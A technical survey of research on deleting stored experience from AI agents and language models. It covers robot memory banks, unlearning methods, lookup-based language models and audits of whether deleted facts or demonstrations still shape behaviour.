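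**Blending.** The robot then looks for a mixture of the retrieved histories that reproduces its own. It gives each retrieved window a coefficient by solving

minimize ½‖Hg − z‖² + λ‖g‖, with g₁ + g₂ + … + g_K = 1

Here z is the robot's recent history, the columns of H are the K retrieved histories, and g is the list of coefficients. The term λ‖g‖ discourages large coefficients. The robot applies the same coefficients to the actions that followed each history. If A contains the first action after each history, the blended action is Ag.

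The weights in Pari and colleagues' method are always positive, so the robot's movement stays within the range of the movements it retrieves. Behavior Predictive Control allows negative coefficients, so the robot can go beyond that range. Suppose the bank contains two demonstrations of reaching for a bag. The arm moved at 4 centimeters per second when the bag was 20 centimeters away, and at 6 centimeters per second when it was 30 centimeters away. If the bag is now 35 centimeters away and we leave out the λ term, coefficients of −0.5 and 1.5 reproduce that distance exactly and give a speed of 7 centimeters per second.

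An overseer who wants the arm to move faster might delete the slower demonstration. The remaining coefficient would then have to be 1, and the speed would fall to 6, because the slower demonstration's negative coefficient had been pushing the speed up. An auditor therefore needs to know the sign of each coefficient as well as its size. Adang and colleagues' plots of drone flights color the demonstrations only by the size of their coefficients.

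**Correction.** The blend leaves some error, because the right action doesn't always change in proportion to the history. The method estimates that error from the retrieved observations, the actions that followed them, and how far each observation differs from the current one. It passes these numbers through a fixed set of randomly chosen cosine functions, averages the results over the retrieved windows to get a list of features φ̄, and multiplies by a matrix of weights W. The robot's action is

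û = Ag + Wᵀφ̄

To find W, the method predicts the action of each window in the bank from other windows that don't overlap it, and records the error. It then chooses the W that best predicts all of these errors, with a penalty on large weights. Every demonstration in the bank thus contributes to W.

### How the robots performed

Adang and colleagues compared their method with π0.5, a large network from the company Physical Intelligence that controls robots using camera images and instructions. They fine-tuned π0.5 on the same demonstrations and gave each system 40 attempts at three tasks with a real robot arm.

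| Task | Behavior Predictive Control | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bag of coffee beans on a drawer | 36 of 40 | 39 of 40 |
| Open a drawer, put a sponge inside and close it | 38 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
| Move a bag from one plate to the opposite one | 34 of 40 | 8 of 40 |

The differences in the first two rows are small enough to be chance. The gap in the third row arises because π0.5 acts only on its current observation, which doesn't show which plate the bag came from once the bag is in midair. The other robot could use its recent history. This result is better evidence for giving a robot some short-term history, which a network could also have, than for keeping demonstrations in a bank.

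Preparation time differed much more. Fine-tuning π0.5 took 20 hours, while fitting Behavior Predictive Control took 30 to 120 seconds on one consumer graphics card. On eight simulated tasks with 1,000 demonstrations each, fitting it took one to five minutes. Its average success rate was 73 percent, compared with 77 percent for π0.5, but its results varied between tasks, and it succeeded only 13 percent of the time on one of them.

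Adang and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see how much each contributed on those eight tasks. Without the correction, average success fell from 73 to 45 percent. Success on one stacking task fell from 96 to 10 percent, but on the simulated coffee task it fell only from 96 to 91 percent. Replacing the fitted measure of closeness with plain distance lowered average success from 73 to 65 percent.

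Much of the robot's skill on some tasks therefore depends on numbers fitted to the entire bank, and deleting a record doesn't change them. Deletion does have some immediate effect on the correction, because its input is the retrieved windows, which would no longer include the deleted ones. But W would still reflect the errors that the deleted demonstration produced during fitting.

The experiment removed the whole correction, so how much this matters for one demonstration is unknown. In a bank of 1,000 similar demonstrations, one probably has little effect on W, but it could have more in a small bank. Adang and colleagues' drone completed 10 of 10 flights through a loop of gates using three demonstrations, and 8 of 10 through a figure eight using four. Deleting one of those demonstrations would leave in place a correction that got a third or a quarter of its data from the deleted flight.

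### What it would take to delete a demonstration

The simplest way to delete a demonstration exactly is to remove it and refit everything. An engineer could update the linear retrieval formula without a full refit by subtracting the deleted windows' share, as with other linear models. The correction is harder to update because the method calculated each window's error using other windows, which may have included deleted ones, so many of the remaining errors would change too. A full refit avoids these separate updates and takes minutes. If the engineer keeps the same random functions and settings, it produces the policy that the method would have produced without the demonstration.

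This holds as long as no other part of the robot has learned from the deleted data. The tabletop arm meets that condition because it used raw 16-by-16-pixel images and had no encoder. The eight simulated tasks used a frozen encoder trained elsewhere. But in simulated tests with robot hands, Adang and colleagues trained an encoder on each task's demonstrations, so exact deletion would also require retraining the encoder. If a robot began saving its own attempts to the bank, later records could also depend on the deleted demonstration.

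The equivalent remedy for π0.5 is to return to the original model and repeat the fine-tuning without the demonstration. That would take 20 hours, at least 600 times as long as refitting the tabletop robot. So the practical advantage of the memory bank here is that it makes refitting quick. After deleting the records, someone must still update the fitted model, which is the step Adang and colleagues criticize trained networks for requiring.

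The size of the deleted record also matters. When each record is a window of 20 steps, a single moment of a demonstration can appear in 20 windows. If an overseer deletes only the window with the largest coefficient, the robot can still retrieve one that starts a step earlier or later and contains almost the same history. Deleting the whole demonstration is therefore more sensible.

Adang and colleagues report task success, the effects of removing components, and computing time. None of their experiments deletes a demonstration and measures what the robot does afterward, although researchers have run such trials with language-model agents. A trial on this robot would need few resources. It would compare three versions of the policy: the original, one with the demonstration deleted but nothing refitted, and a never-exposed control fitted without the demonstration. The researchers could give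 all three the same recorded histories and compare the actions they propose before any arm moves. Any difference between the second and third versions would show how much the demonstration still influences the policy after it is deleted.

### Explanations drawn from episodic memory

Some researchers have used an agent's memories to explain its behavior to people. Such an explanation helps an overseer choose what to delete only if it cites the memories that controlled the action.

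*Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot that had to find its way through six rooms. During learning, the robot recorded each action it took in each room. It then estimated an action's probability of success by dividing the number of times the action had been part of a successful run by the total number of times it had taken that action. A robot could use this probability to explain a choice, for example by saying that the left-hand door had a 73.6 percent chance of leading to the goal. Cruz and colleagues reasoned that people without technical training would find this easier to understand than a value estimate of −0.181.

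But the robot chose its actions using the value estimates, which it learned separately by ordinary reinforcement learning. Erasing the episodic memory would change the explanation but not the robot's choices. The value estimates and the memory-based probabilities of success usually agree because both come from the same experience, but they can rank actions differently because only the value estimates discount later rewards. A robot might prefer a short, slightly riskier route even when a longer one has a higher estimated probability of success. Cruz and colleagues compared this method with two others that need less memory and found that all three produced similar probabilities. That supports using the probabilities as estimates of success, but it doesn't show that they reflect what caused an action.

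Blakeman and Mareschal (2022), in *Generating Explanations from Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Episodic Memory*, describe an agent whose memory does play a part in its decisions. The agent has a neural network and a small memory of states that the network evaluated badly during training. Its estimate of a state's value is

V = βV_memory + (1 − β)V_network

where V_memory is the value stored with the closest remembered state. The share β approaches 1 as the current state gets closer to that remembered state. To produce an explanation, the agent performs the task once more after training and lists each memory it used, along with the action it took. It keeps only memories with a share above 0.5.

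Blakeman and Mareschal tested these lists by giving them to new agents. In two grid mazes, agents that received a list from the best trained agent solved the task in about 250 episodes and learned much faster than agents without one. Lists of randomly chosen memories helped almost as much in the mazes, but much less in a harder task in which a car must rock back and forth to gain enough momentum to climb a hill. The selected memories were therefore useful for teaching, at least in the harder task.

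A memory that is useful for teaching didn't necessarily control the original agent's action. A share of 0.6 means that the memory supplied most of the weight in one estimate, but the network alone might have favored the same action. There is some reason to expect the memories to matter, since the agent stores states that its network found difficult. But the blended value also trains the network, which may have caught up by the end of training. In versions of the agent with a separate policy network, the blended value helps with training but doesn't select the action.

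Deleting the listed memories and repeating the task would have tested directly whether those memories controlled the agent's behavior, but Blakeman and Mareschal did not do this. Even that test would not have removed single experiences, because the agent's memory entries shift toward new states as it learns. One entry can combine many visits, so it doesn't count as a stored case in the sense used here.

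### Removing experience from trained weights

When an agent keeps no memory bank, its developers have to change its weights to make it forget a case. *TRAJDELETER* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this for agents trained on a fixed set of recorded trajectories. Its first phase trains the agent to assign low values to the states and actions in the trajectories it should forget, while keeping values high for the rest. These goals pull the weights in opposite directions, which can make the agent unstable, so the second phase trains it to match the original agent's values on the remaining trajectories.

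To check whether the modified agent has forgotten the targeted trajectories, Gong and colleagues fine-tune copies of the original agent as examples of agents that have learned from them. They slightly alter the states in a trajectory to get a range of test cases, then compare the values that the copies and the modified agent assign. If the values differ enough, they count the trajectory as forgotten. The test makes some mistakes. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, is about 0.88, where 1 is perfect.

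By this test, the method removed an average of 94.8 percent of the targeted trajectories across six learning algorithms and three simulated movement tasks. It took about 1.5 percent of the time needed to retrain from scratch. The modified agents earned average rewards within about 2 percent of what agents retrained without the trajectories earned.

These are good results for speed and for preserving performance, but the test doesn't establish exact deletion. An agent can differ from agents that learned from a trajectory and still not resemble one that never saw it. Suppose a dataset contains ten nearly identical recordings of a robot walking well, and the developers want to remove one. An agent retrained on the other nine would still assign high values to the states in the removed recording, so the test might wrongly indicate that it had learned from that recording. An agent trained to assign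 low values to those states would pass. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that it is uncertain whether approximate methods like theirs satisfy legal requirements for deletion.

If the same ratio held for a 20-hour training run, the method would need 18 minutes to remove a trajectory approximately. For the robot arm, refitting Behavior Predictive Control without a demonstration takes less time and is exact where the encoder allows it.

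*Reinforcement Unlearning* (Ye, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) presents an earlier method for removing the influence of a whole environment, such as the layout of a building in which an agent trained. In one version, the agent moves through the environment at random to collect experience. The developers then fine-tune it to lower its value estimates there while keeping them unchanged elsewhere. In the other, they change how the environment responds to actions and train the agent in the changed environment, so that it learns incorrect information. Ye and colleagues report that both versions preserve performance in the remaining environments. They also test whether an observer who watches the agent act can work out the layout of the environment it was meant to forget. If the observer does much worse than before unlearning, they conclude that the agent has forgotten it.

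Ye and colleagues define forgetting an environment as performing worse in it, and they acknowledge that this may not match the usual standard of an agent retrained without the data. The difference would matter to the delivery robot's overseer. A robot that had never visited the third floor would probably manage most of the doors there using what it had learned on other floors, but one trained to do badly on that floor could struggle with all of them, including those it had always handled well.

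## Experiments with language models that keep facts in a database

Removing knowledge from a network's weights after training is either slow or approximate, so some researchers have tried to keep it out of the weights. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, trained small language models to look facts up in a database as they write. If the weights never held a fact, deleting its database entry should be enough to remove it. An entry such as Napoleon's date of birth differs from a stored case because it records no past situation, action or outcome. But an overseer can still delete entries individually, and checking whether an answer is correct is easier than scoring a change in behavior.

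### Training a model to look facts up

Language models learn by predicting text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When an ordinary model trains on the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769", its errors in predicting the date change its weights. After enough repetitions, it can produce the date without looking it up.

A Limited Memory Language Model trains on a version of the same text in which the facts are marked. Zhao and colleagues first had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, mark the facts in 1,000 documents. They then trained a smaller model to spot poor annotations, such as lookups that nothing earlier in the text called for, and discarded the worst tenth. They used the rest to train another small model, which marked the facts in the full training text, about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia.

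Each fact has an entity, a relation and a value. The annotated text contains a lookup just before the words that state the fact:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

The same facts, 54.6 million in all, make up the database. During training, the model minimizes a loss, a measure of its prediction errors, that leaves out the looked-up values:

L = −Σ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

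Here xₜ is the token at position t, and p is the probability the model assigned to it. The factor mₜ is 0 for the tokens of a looked-up value and for the marker that closes the lookup, and 1 for all other tokens. The model is therefore trained to write the query "Napoleon, Birth Date" but not to predict the date inside the brackets. The date after the brackets also counts toward the loss, but the model can copy it from its context, so memorizing it would do little to reduce the loss.

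As it generates text, the trained model writes a query wherever it predicts that a lookup belongs. The system embeds the query and finds the most similar entry in the database. If the similarity is at least 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match, the system inserts that entry's value and the model continues from there. Otherwise the system inserts the word "unknown".

### The TOFU forgetting test

Zhao and colleagues tested deletion with the *TOFU* benchmark (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 invented 200 authors for it and wrote 20 questions and answers about each. Since the authors don't exist, a model can learn about them only from this dataset. Researchers train a model on all 4,000 questions and answers, then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors. As a control, they train a second model on only the remaining authors, so it has never seen the ones to be forgotten.

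The test compares the two models using a truth ratio, calculated for each question about a forgotten author:

R = (average probability of five wrong answers) / (probability of the right answer)

Both probabilities are per token, so that long answers don't score lower just because of their length. The right answer is a paraphrase, because a model may give a higher probability to the exact wording it was trained on. Suppose a model that has learned about an author gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 per token and the wrong answers an average of 0.1. Its ratio of wrong to right is 0.2. A model that has never encountered the author might give 0.3 to both, for a ratio of 1.

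"Forget quality" is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on these ratios. For every possible value of R, the test compares the share of questions that fall below it in each model, then takes the largest gap, D. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution. With n questions, it is approximately 2·exp(−nD²), a formula given in *Temper-Then-Tilt* (2026). Researchers usually count a p-value above 0.05 as successful forgetting.

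This is a better standard than the one Gong and colleagues used for deleted trajectories, which checked only that a model had moved away from what it learned. A model that assigns the right answers an unnaturally low probability also fails this standard, because it differs from the control.

But a high p-value means only that the test found no clear difference. By the formula above, a test on ten authors with 200 questions gives a p-value above 0.05 whenever the largest gap is under about 14 percentage points. For a single author with 20 questions, the gap could reach 43 points. The test gets weaker as the deletion gets smaller, which is a problem for an overseer who wants to delete one record. *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth* (2025) also reports that the result depends heavily on whether the right answer is paraphrased or in its original wording. Researchers still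 use the measure, for example in *TULIP* (2026).

### Deleting the invented authors

Zhao and colleagues deleted the database entries for ten invented authors and changed nothing else. The p-value rose above 0.05, and the model did as well as before on questions about the other invented authors, real authors and general facts.

The comparison method was Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), a leading method for editing weights. NPO trains a model further to steer it away from the answers it should forget. It lowered the model's general performance and made it worse at answering questions about the invented authors it was supposed to remember. Because the same weights store facts about all the authors, changes meant for ten of them affected the others.

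This is good evidence that deleting records can match a never-exposed control, but weaker evidence about the special pretraining than it seems. An earlier version of the work, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (2025), reports that the tested model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an ordinary language model from Meta. Zhao and colleagues taught it to use lookups by fine-tuning it on annotated Wikipedia text and then on annotated questions about the invented authors. Its original training could not have covered those authors, so its weights held no earlier knowledge of them. The same model might well have answered questions about Napoleon even after someone deleted his entry.

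The comparison with NPO is also uneven. Zhao and colleagues calculated the lookup model's probabilities from annotated answers and NPO's from plain text, and they warn that the two aren't directly comparable. Forget quality depends on those probabilities. This problem doesn't affect the measure of how closely the models' written answers match the correct ones, and deletion preserved knowledge of the remaining authors better than NPO did on that measure too.

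### Co-LMLM

In *Co-LMLM* (Feldman, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), the value of a database entry can be any short stretch of text, so a fact no longer has to fit the pattern of entity, relation and value. To look up a fact, the model produces a marker, and the system searches using the numbers in the network's last layer at that point as the embedding, rather than a query written in words. During training, a second loss pulls this embedding toward that of a question the fact would answer and away from those of other questions. As before, the prediction loss leaves out the inserted facts.

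The new format lets the database cover more. Wikipedia alone gave about 240 million entries, and adding general web text brought the total to about 2.2 billion. An auditor can still read each retrieved value and find its source document, but can no longer read the query.

A Co-LMLM model with 360 million parameters correctly answered 21.2 percent of a set of deliberately difficult factual questions. An ordinary model of the same size, trained on the same Wikipedia text, correctly answered 0.3 percent. Feldman and colleagues also repeated the ten-author deletion with a model that had learned to use lookups throughout pretraining. This model also passed the forgetting test without losing general performance, and NPO again damaged the model it was applied to.

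A log of the entries Co-LMLM retrieves would explain most of its mistakes. Feldman and colleagues examined 100 of its answers to questions about obscure subjects and found 45 errors. Co-LMLM had retrieved the wrong entry in 32 of them, had not looked up the relevant fact in 12, and had retrieved the right answer but failed to use it in one.

Both teams also switched off the database to see what the models could do with their weights alone. The table shows scores in percent for Zhao and colleagues' model with 382 million parameters and for the version of Co-LMLM trained on web text as well as Wikipedia. TriviaQA and PopQA contain questions, T-REx contains statements missing their last word, and FactScore is the share of correct claims in a generated biography.

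| Model and test | Ordinary model | Lookup model, database off | Lookup model, database on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues, T-REx | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |
| Zhao and colleagues, FactScore | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 |
| Co-LMLM, TriviaQA | 18.6 | 9.2 | 36.9 |
| Co-LMLM, PopQA | 18.9 | 17.3 | 50.6 |
| Co-LMLM, T-REx | 50.5 | 33.3 | 54.5 |
| Co-LMLM, FactScore | 11.9 | 16.2 | 33.3 |

Both teams emphasize the large drops between the last two columns. Those drops show that the models rely on the database, but testing whether training kept facts out of the weights requires comparing the lookup model with the database off to the ordinary model. On TriviaQA and T-REx, the lookup models with the database off did much worse than the ordinary ones, so their weights apparently held fewer facts. On PopQA and FactScore, they did about as well or better, which gives no sign that their weights held fewer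 facts.

The scores are also well above zero. Some correct answers are guesses, since a model can often complete a statement like "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian ___" with a common occupation. But Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that some factual knowledge remains in the weights.

### Auditing deletions fact by fact

Forget quality gives one number for a whole set of deletions. If a model still answers some questions correctly, the number doesn't show whether the answers came from its weights or from other entries. Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, separated the two by testing the 382-million-parameter model on each fact under three conditions:

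- with the database intact;
- with the fact deleted and retrieval still on;
- with the fact deleted and retrieval off.

A correct answer in the last condition must come from the weights or a lucky guess. If the model answers correctly with retrieval on but not with it off, it must have used another entry.

One of the facts was that the capital of the United States is Washington, D.C. With the database intact, a query for "United States, Capital" can match the entry that states this. Raeesi and Roed deleted that entry and any others that stated the same fact using different names for the country or the relation. In one database, this left an entry stating that the "Seat of Government" of the "Government of United States" is Washington, D.C. With retrieval on, the model found this entry and still answered "Washington, D.C."

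With retrieval off, the system returns "unknown" for every lookup, so the model can name the city only from its weights. Raeesi and Roed asked the model direct questions in this condition, and it never gave the deleted answer for any fact in that database.

Another database had only one entry from which the model could get the capital, but it also had an entry for the country's largest city. After the first entry was deleted, the model retrieved the second and answered "New York City", although it had answered correctly before. An agent that acts on such answers could become less reliable even when a deletion successfully removes a fact.

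### What survived, and where

Raeesi and Roed ran the audit on thirteen databases. One used facts from the database that Zhao and colleagues released. The other twelve covered countries, politicians and sports, with four versions for each topic designed to make deletion easier or harder. They asked about each of the 2,038 facts in six ways, including direct questions, sentences to complete and questions preceded by examples, which gave 12,228 tests of deletion.

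With retrieval off, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11 percent of tests, or about 14 times. With retrieval on, it gave deleted answers much more often with some databases than with others. This almost always happened because another entry supplied the answer.

| Database | What it contains | Correct before deletion | Correct after deletion, retrieval on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released | Facts from Wikipedia | 46% | 0.7% |
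| Base | One entry for each fact | 33% | 3.7% |
| Alias | Facts stated under alternative names | 33% | 6.2% |
| Collision | Similar entries with different values | 46% | 7.2% |
| Noise | Differently worded entries with the same value | 33% | 13.6% |

The number of surviving answers depended mainly on which entries remained, and less on the wording of the prompt. Averaged over the databases, between 6.1 and 9.9 percent of deleted answers survived, depending on the type of prompt. Near-duplicate cases can similarly preserve an action's estimated value in episodic control.

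The 13.6 percent figure makes deletion look more effective than it was. Before anything was deleted, the model answered only a third of questions about the Noise databases correctly, so its accuracy afterward was about two-fifths of what it had been. The model also scored close to zero on three of the twelve custom databases, which supplied almost a quarter of the tests, even when they were intact, so deletion couldn't lower its accuracy there. Without one of these three, the Noise database about politicians, the survival rate for the Noise version is about 20 percent. For the Noise database about countries, the rate ranged from 23 to 46 percent, depending on the prompt.

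A setting in the audit may explain part of this survival. When no entry reached the similarity threshold of 0.6, Raeesi and Roed's system returned the nearest one anyway, whereas Zhao and colleagues describe returning "unknown". A strict threshold would probably block some of the weaker matches, but not a paraphrase similar enough to pass. Raeesi and Roed did not test other thresholds.

The low rate for the released database (four surviving answers in 600 tests of 100 facts) is encouraging but rests on little evidence. Raeesi and Roed leave an audit of all 54.6 million entries to future work, and a larger database could contain more paraphrases of any fact.

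The model was trained to copy whatever a lookup returns, so getting "unknown" back may keep it from giving an answer that its weights could supply. Feldman and colleagues avoided this problem by preventing their model from starting a lookup. The 0.11 percent figure therefore shows that the model rarely gives a deleted answer after a failed lookup, but not that its weights contain almost no facts. Zhao and colleagues' model of the same size could still complete 38.5 percent of T-REx statements with its database off.

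The audit also lacked a control model that had never been exposed to the facts, because Raeesi and Roed used the same trained weights throughout. The forgetting test has such a control but doesn't show where an answer came from. An auditor would learn more by giving the exposed model and the control the same questions under all three conditions.

Raeesi and Roed suggest two ways to make deletion more complete. An administrator could delete every entry within some distance of the target, or store different wordings of a fact as pointers to a single record, so that deleting the record removes them all. They did not test either method. As in episodic control, deleting by distance could also remove accurate records, such as the one for the country's largest city. Pointers work only if someone recognizes the duplicates when they are added to the database.

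### The price of the separation

Keeping facts in a database made little difference to these models' performance on general language tasks. Zhao and colleagues' largest model averaged 37.8 percent on five tests of language understanding, compared with 37.7 for an ordinary model. Co-LMLM scored 40.6 percent, compared with 41.8 for an ordinary model, when both trained on Wikipedia, and 55.1 compared with 55.0 when they also trained on web text. Factual accuracy improved considerably. On the biography test, the model with 382 million parameters scored 31.9 percent, close to the 34.0 of an ordinary model with 7 billion.

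The main drawback is that someone has to mark the facts in the training text before the model trains on it, because a missed fact counts toward the loss like any other text. Feldman and colleagues checked their annotations in passages from 25 documents and found that they had missed only 19 of 723 facts. They also found that some training questions gave away facts stated later in the document, which can put those facts into the weights. Even a small error rate leaves many facts unmarked across billions of tokens, and an administrator who receives a deletion request may not know whether the annotator caught every mention of the fact. Lookups also lengthen the text the model has to process, although Co-LMLM adds less text because it doesn't write out its queries.

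The models in these experiments all have at most about a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Neither team has shown that the separation holds in a model large enough to run a capable agent. Larger models can memorize a fact from fewer repetitions, so the mentions that annotators miss might matter more in them.

These experiments also concern facts, not skills or choices of action. The training method works because an annotator can mark the words that state a fact and exclude them from the loss. An annotator could mark "the third-floor door sticks", but the delivery robot's tendency to push harder when a door resists may come from thousands of examples, none of which states it. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general abilities like this in the weights, and they describe extending the method beyond facts about particular entities as an open problem.

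The clean deletions also depended on special training, so an overseer can't expect them from an ordinary model connected to a database.

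## Experiments on what the weights supply when memory changes

Most agents run on ordinary pretrained language models, which, unlike Limited Memory Language Models, were not designed to keep facts out of the weights. When such a model gets a memory bank, the same knowledge may be in both the bank and the weights, and deleting a record removes it only from the bank. The effect of deleting a case then depends on what the weights supply in its place.

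### Content, habits and interpretation

Suppose the delivery robot runs on a language model, and its overseer deletes the case in which it shoved the glass door. The weights could still influence what it does there in three ways:

- **Deleted content.** If developers also trained the model on that recording, it may know that the door sticks with nothing retrieved.
- **A general habit.** The model may push harder whenever a door resists, because thousands of other examples taught it to.
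- **An interpretation rule.** The model has learned some way of turning retrieved cases into actions. It might copy any shove that once worked, and it will go on treating the remaining cases that way.

Retraining without the recording would remove only the content, while changing the interpretation rule would affect how the robot uses every stored case.

### Contradicting what a model already knows

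Knowledge-conflict experiments test whether a model answers from its weights or from the text it is given. Researchers ask a model a question without help, then ask it again after a statement that contradicts its answer, and count how often the new answer follows the statement. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of telling a model that the capital of France is London.

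Early studies disagreed on how often models keep their trained answers when a passage contradicts them. Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the correct name in a passage with a wrong one, and seven models kept their trained answers about 47 percent of the time. Xie and colleagues (2024) used fluent passages that supported a wrong answer throughout, and models accepted that answer about 96 percent of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, attributes the difference to the passages. When only the name is swapped, the other details still fit the original name, which gives the model evidence of an error.

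Jeripity Venkata also tested five newer models on 450 questions, such as who directed a particular film. When a single contradicting sentence preceded the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1 percent of the time, GPT-5.5 98.4 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash 97.6 percent. In another version, the conversation already contained the model's own answer, and the contradicting sentence came from "a new source". Claude's rate fell to 85.1 percent and GPT-5.5's to 84.0 percent. In this version, all five models kept their answers more often when the subject was well known. Llama 4 Maverick followed the sentence on 84.6 percent of questions about the most obscure subjects but only 53.8 percent about the most famous.

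Instructions mattered even more. When Jeripity Venkata told models to rely only on the document, they followed it almost every time. When the models were told to use their own knowledge, they followed the document in 6 to 71 percent of cases, depending on the model.

The effect of fame is a sign of content in the weights, since famous facts appear more often in training data. The effect of instructions comes from the interpretation rule, because the weights had the same content under both sets of instructions. The weights of a model that follows a retrieved statement 98 percent of the time may therefore still contain the contrary fact. On obscure subjects, they may contain no fact for the statement to override.

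*FutureBench* (2026) separates these possibilities by giving models false passages about events before and after their training cutoffs. Every model tested on both groups accepted fewer false answers about the earlier events, which its training data could have covered. o4-mini's resistance weakened in a second condition, labeled Verify, where it switched to the false answer on 976 questions about earlier events and away from it on only six. GPT-5.1's accuracy with true passages also fell, from 92.3 to 62.5 percent.

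An agent's decisions usually depend on several records rather than one sentence. *The Table Says Otherwise* (2026) tests something closer to this by changing values throughout a database and comparing models' answers to the same questions before and after. Models generally did worse on the altered database, and relied more on familiar facts as the questions required longer chains of reasoning. In many of the answers that changed, the model began to justify its answer with real-world knowledge instead of the values in the table. Stronger models handled long chains better but still did worse on the altered database.

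These experiments all replace a record with a contradictory one, whereas deletion leaves no record to contradict the weights. The closest they come to testing deletion is the initial question, asked without any record, which the model answers from its training. To stop an agent from acting on a false belief in its weights, an overseer may therefore do better to add a correcting record than to delete the one that states the belief.

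Deleting a record also rarely leaves the prompt empty, because the search returns the next nearest one. Jeripity Venkata cites a study by Cheng and colleagues (2024) in which irrelevant passages led models to disregard their trained answers more than 60 percent of the time. An agent could therefore behave differently with its memory switched off than with a poor match in place of the deleted record.

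### Cleaning the weights and leaving the memory

In *Can Agents Truly Forget?*, Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the reverse of record deletion. They took two 8-billion-parameter language models that had learned about the 200 invented authors in the TOFU benchmark. They tried to remove information about ten of those authors from the weights, then gave the resulting models a memory, a search tool or both.

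They used three removal methods: Gradient Difference, KL minimization and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO). Gradient Difference trains the model to make larger errors on the ten authors while training it normally on the others. KL minimization also increases the errors on the ten, but keeps the model's predictions about the others close to what they were. All six modified models used the same memory records, which came from Mem0, a system that extracts records from text and retrieves the most relevant ones.

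The scores below measure how many words an answer shares with the reference answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and removal method | Ten authors, no memory | Ten authors, with memory | Other authors, no memory | Other authors, with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, none | 49.8 | not tested | 50.2 | not tested |
| Llama, Gradient Difference | 43.5 | 44.7 | 48.7 | 69.7 |
| Llama, KL | 47.9 | 45.9 | 50.4 | 71.2 |
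| Llama, NPO | 27.0 | 32.1 | 34.4 | 46.9 |
| Qwen, none | 43.6 | not tested | 43.4 | not tested |
| Qwen, Gradient Difference | 20.9 | 22.0 | 32.0 | 52.6 |
| Qwen, KL | 16.8 | 30.1 | 19.1 | 48.8 |
| Qwen, NPO | 21.9 | 27.5 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

The rows without removal show what emptying a memory bank would achieve if the model had also trained on the bank's contents. With no memory, both models did as well on questions about the ten authors as on questions about the rest.

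Adding memory raised the scores for the ten authors in five of the six modified models. Lin and colleagues conclude that memory can restore answers removed from the weights. That is surely possible, since a model can copy a fact from its prompt, but these scores are weaker evidence for it than they seem, because memory added an average of 22 points for the other authors and only 4 for the ten. The article is also inconsistent about what the memory held. Its dataset description implies that the records covered all 200 authors, while a caption states that the memory contained no record of the authors to be forgotten.

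In one example, a Qwen model with the memory correctly mentioned that an author's mother was a zoologist, but without the memory it did not. This favors the first account. But if the records were in the memory, the modified models made surprisingly little use of them. If they were not, the small gains must have come from something else, such as records of other authors that showed the model how to phrase an answer. Testing the unmodified models with the same memory would have helped settle this.

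The search tool lowered average scores from 29.7 to 12.9 for the ten authors and from 34.9 to 17.3 for the rest. The drop came more from failures to answer than from forgetting, as Qwen returned a blank answer to between 24 and 58 percent of questions, depending on the removal method. The ranking of the methods also changed when both memory and search were available. On its own, the Qwen model modified by KL minimization had the lowest score for the ten authors, at 16.8, but in the complete system it had the highest of the three Qwen agents, at 36.9. It hardly ever called the search tool in that test, so the tool's availability alone may have changed how it answered.

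These scores measure deleted content only roughly. Answers from a model that had never encountered an author would still share some words with the reference answers, so complete forgetting would score above zero. The benchmark's design includes a never-exposed control that could be used to measure this baseline, but Lin and colleagues report no scores for it.

### Removing from both places

In *Agentic Unlearning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a method that removes information from weights and memory together. They are concerned about a loop they call backflow, in which a model reproduces deleted information from its weights, the agent saves the answer as a new record, and a later search retrieves it.

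Their method, Synchronized Backflow Unlearning, starts with the memory:

1. It puts the deleted records on a blocklist that the search consults before returning results.
2. It follows a provenance graph from those records to the summaries, reflections and other items that the agent produced from them.
3. It deletes items that depend only on the deleted records. It keeps items that also have other sources, and marks reflections as outdated.
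4. It deletes the records themselves and their embeddings.

Under the third step, a summary of ten door crossings would survive the deletion of one crossing, possibly with that crossing's details still in the text. Wang and colleagues' stricter formal definition requires removing every item that depends on the deleted one.

The method then trains the weights to minimize

L = L_retain + λT² · KL(p ‖ p_random)

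L_retain is the ordinary prediction error on material the model should keep. The KL term measures how far the model's output probabilities on the deleted material are from those of an untrained network with random weights. The temperature T smooths both sets of probabilities, and λ sets how strongly the method pushes toward forgetting. Cleaning the memory first prevents the model from retrieving the deleted material during this training and relearning it.

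Wang and colleagues tested the method on a medical language model with 8 billion parameters and a memory of 2,000 entries. Across three sets of medical questions, the model averaged 77.7 percent without the memory and 87.8 percent with it, so the weights alone could supply most of the correct answers. They then deleted 100 questions from one set and also tested each half of the method separately.

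| Version | Accuracy on deleted questions | Accuracy on unseen questions | Membership test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 89.3% | 91.0% | 0.637 |
| Memory cleaned only | 85.7% | 88.3% | 0.621 |
| Weights changed only | 74.3% | 91.0% | 0.583 |
| Both | 73.0% | 92.5% | 0.552 |

The membership test measures how well an attacker can use the model's errors to tell which questions were in its training data, and 0.5 means no better than chance. By this measure, cleaning both the weights and the memory worked best. When Wang and colleagues cleaned only the memory, its accuracy on the deleted questions fell from 78 to 14 percent, so the records had largely gone. The agent's accuracy fell only from 89.3 to 85.7 percent, a drop that could be chance.

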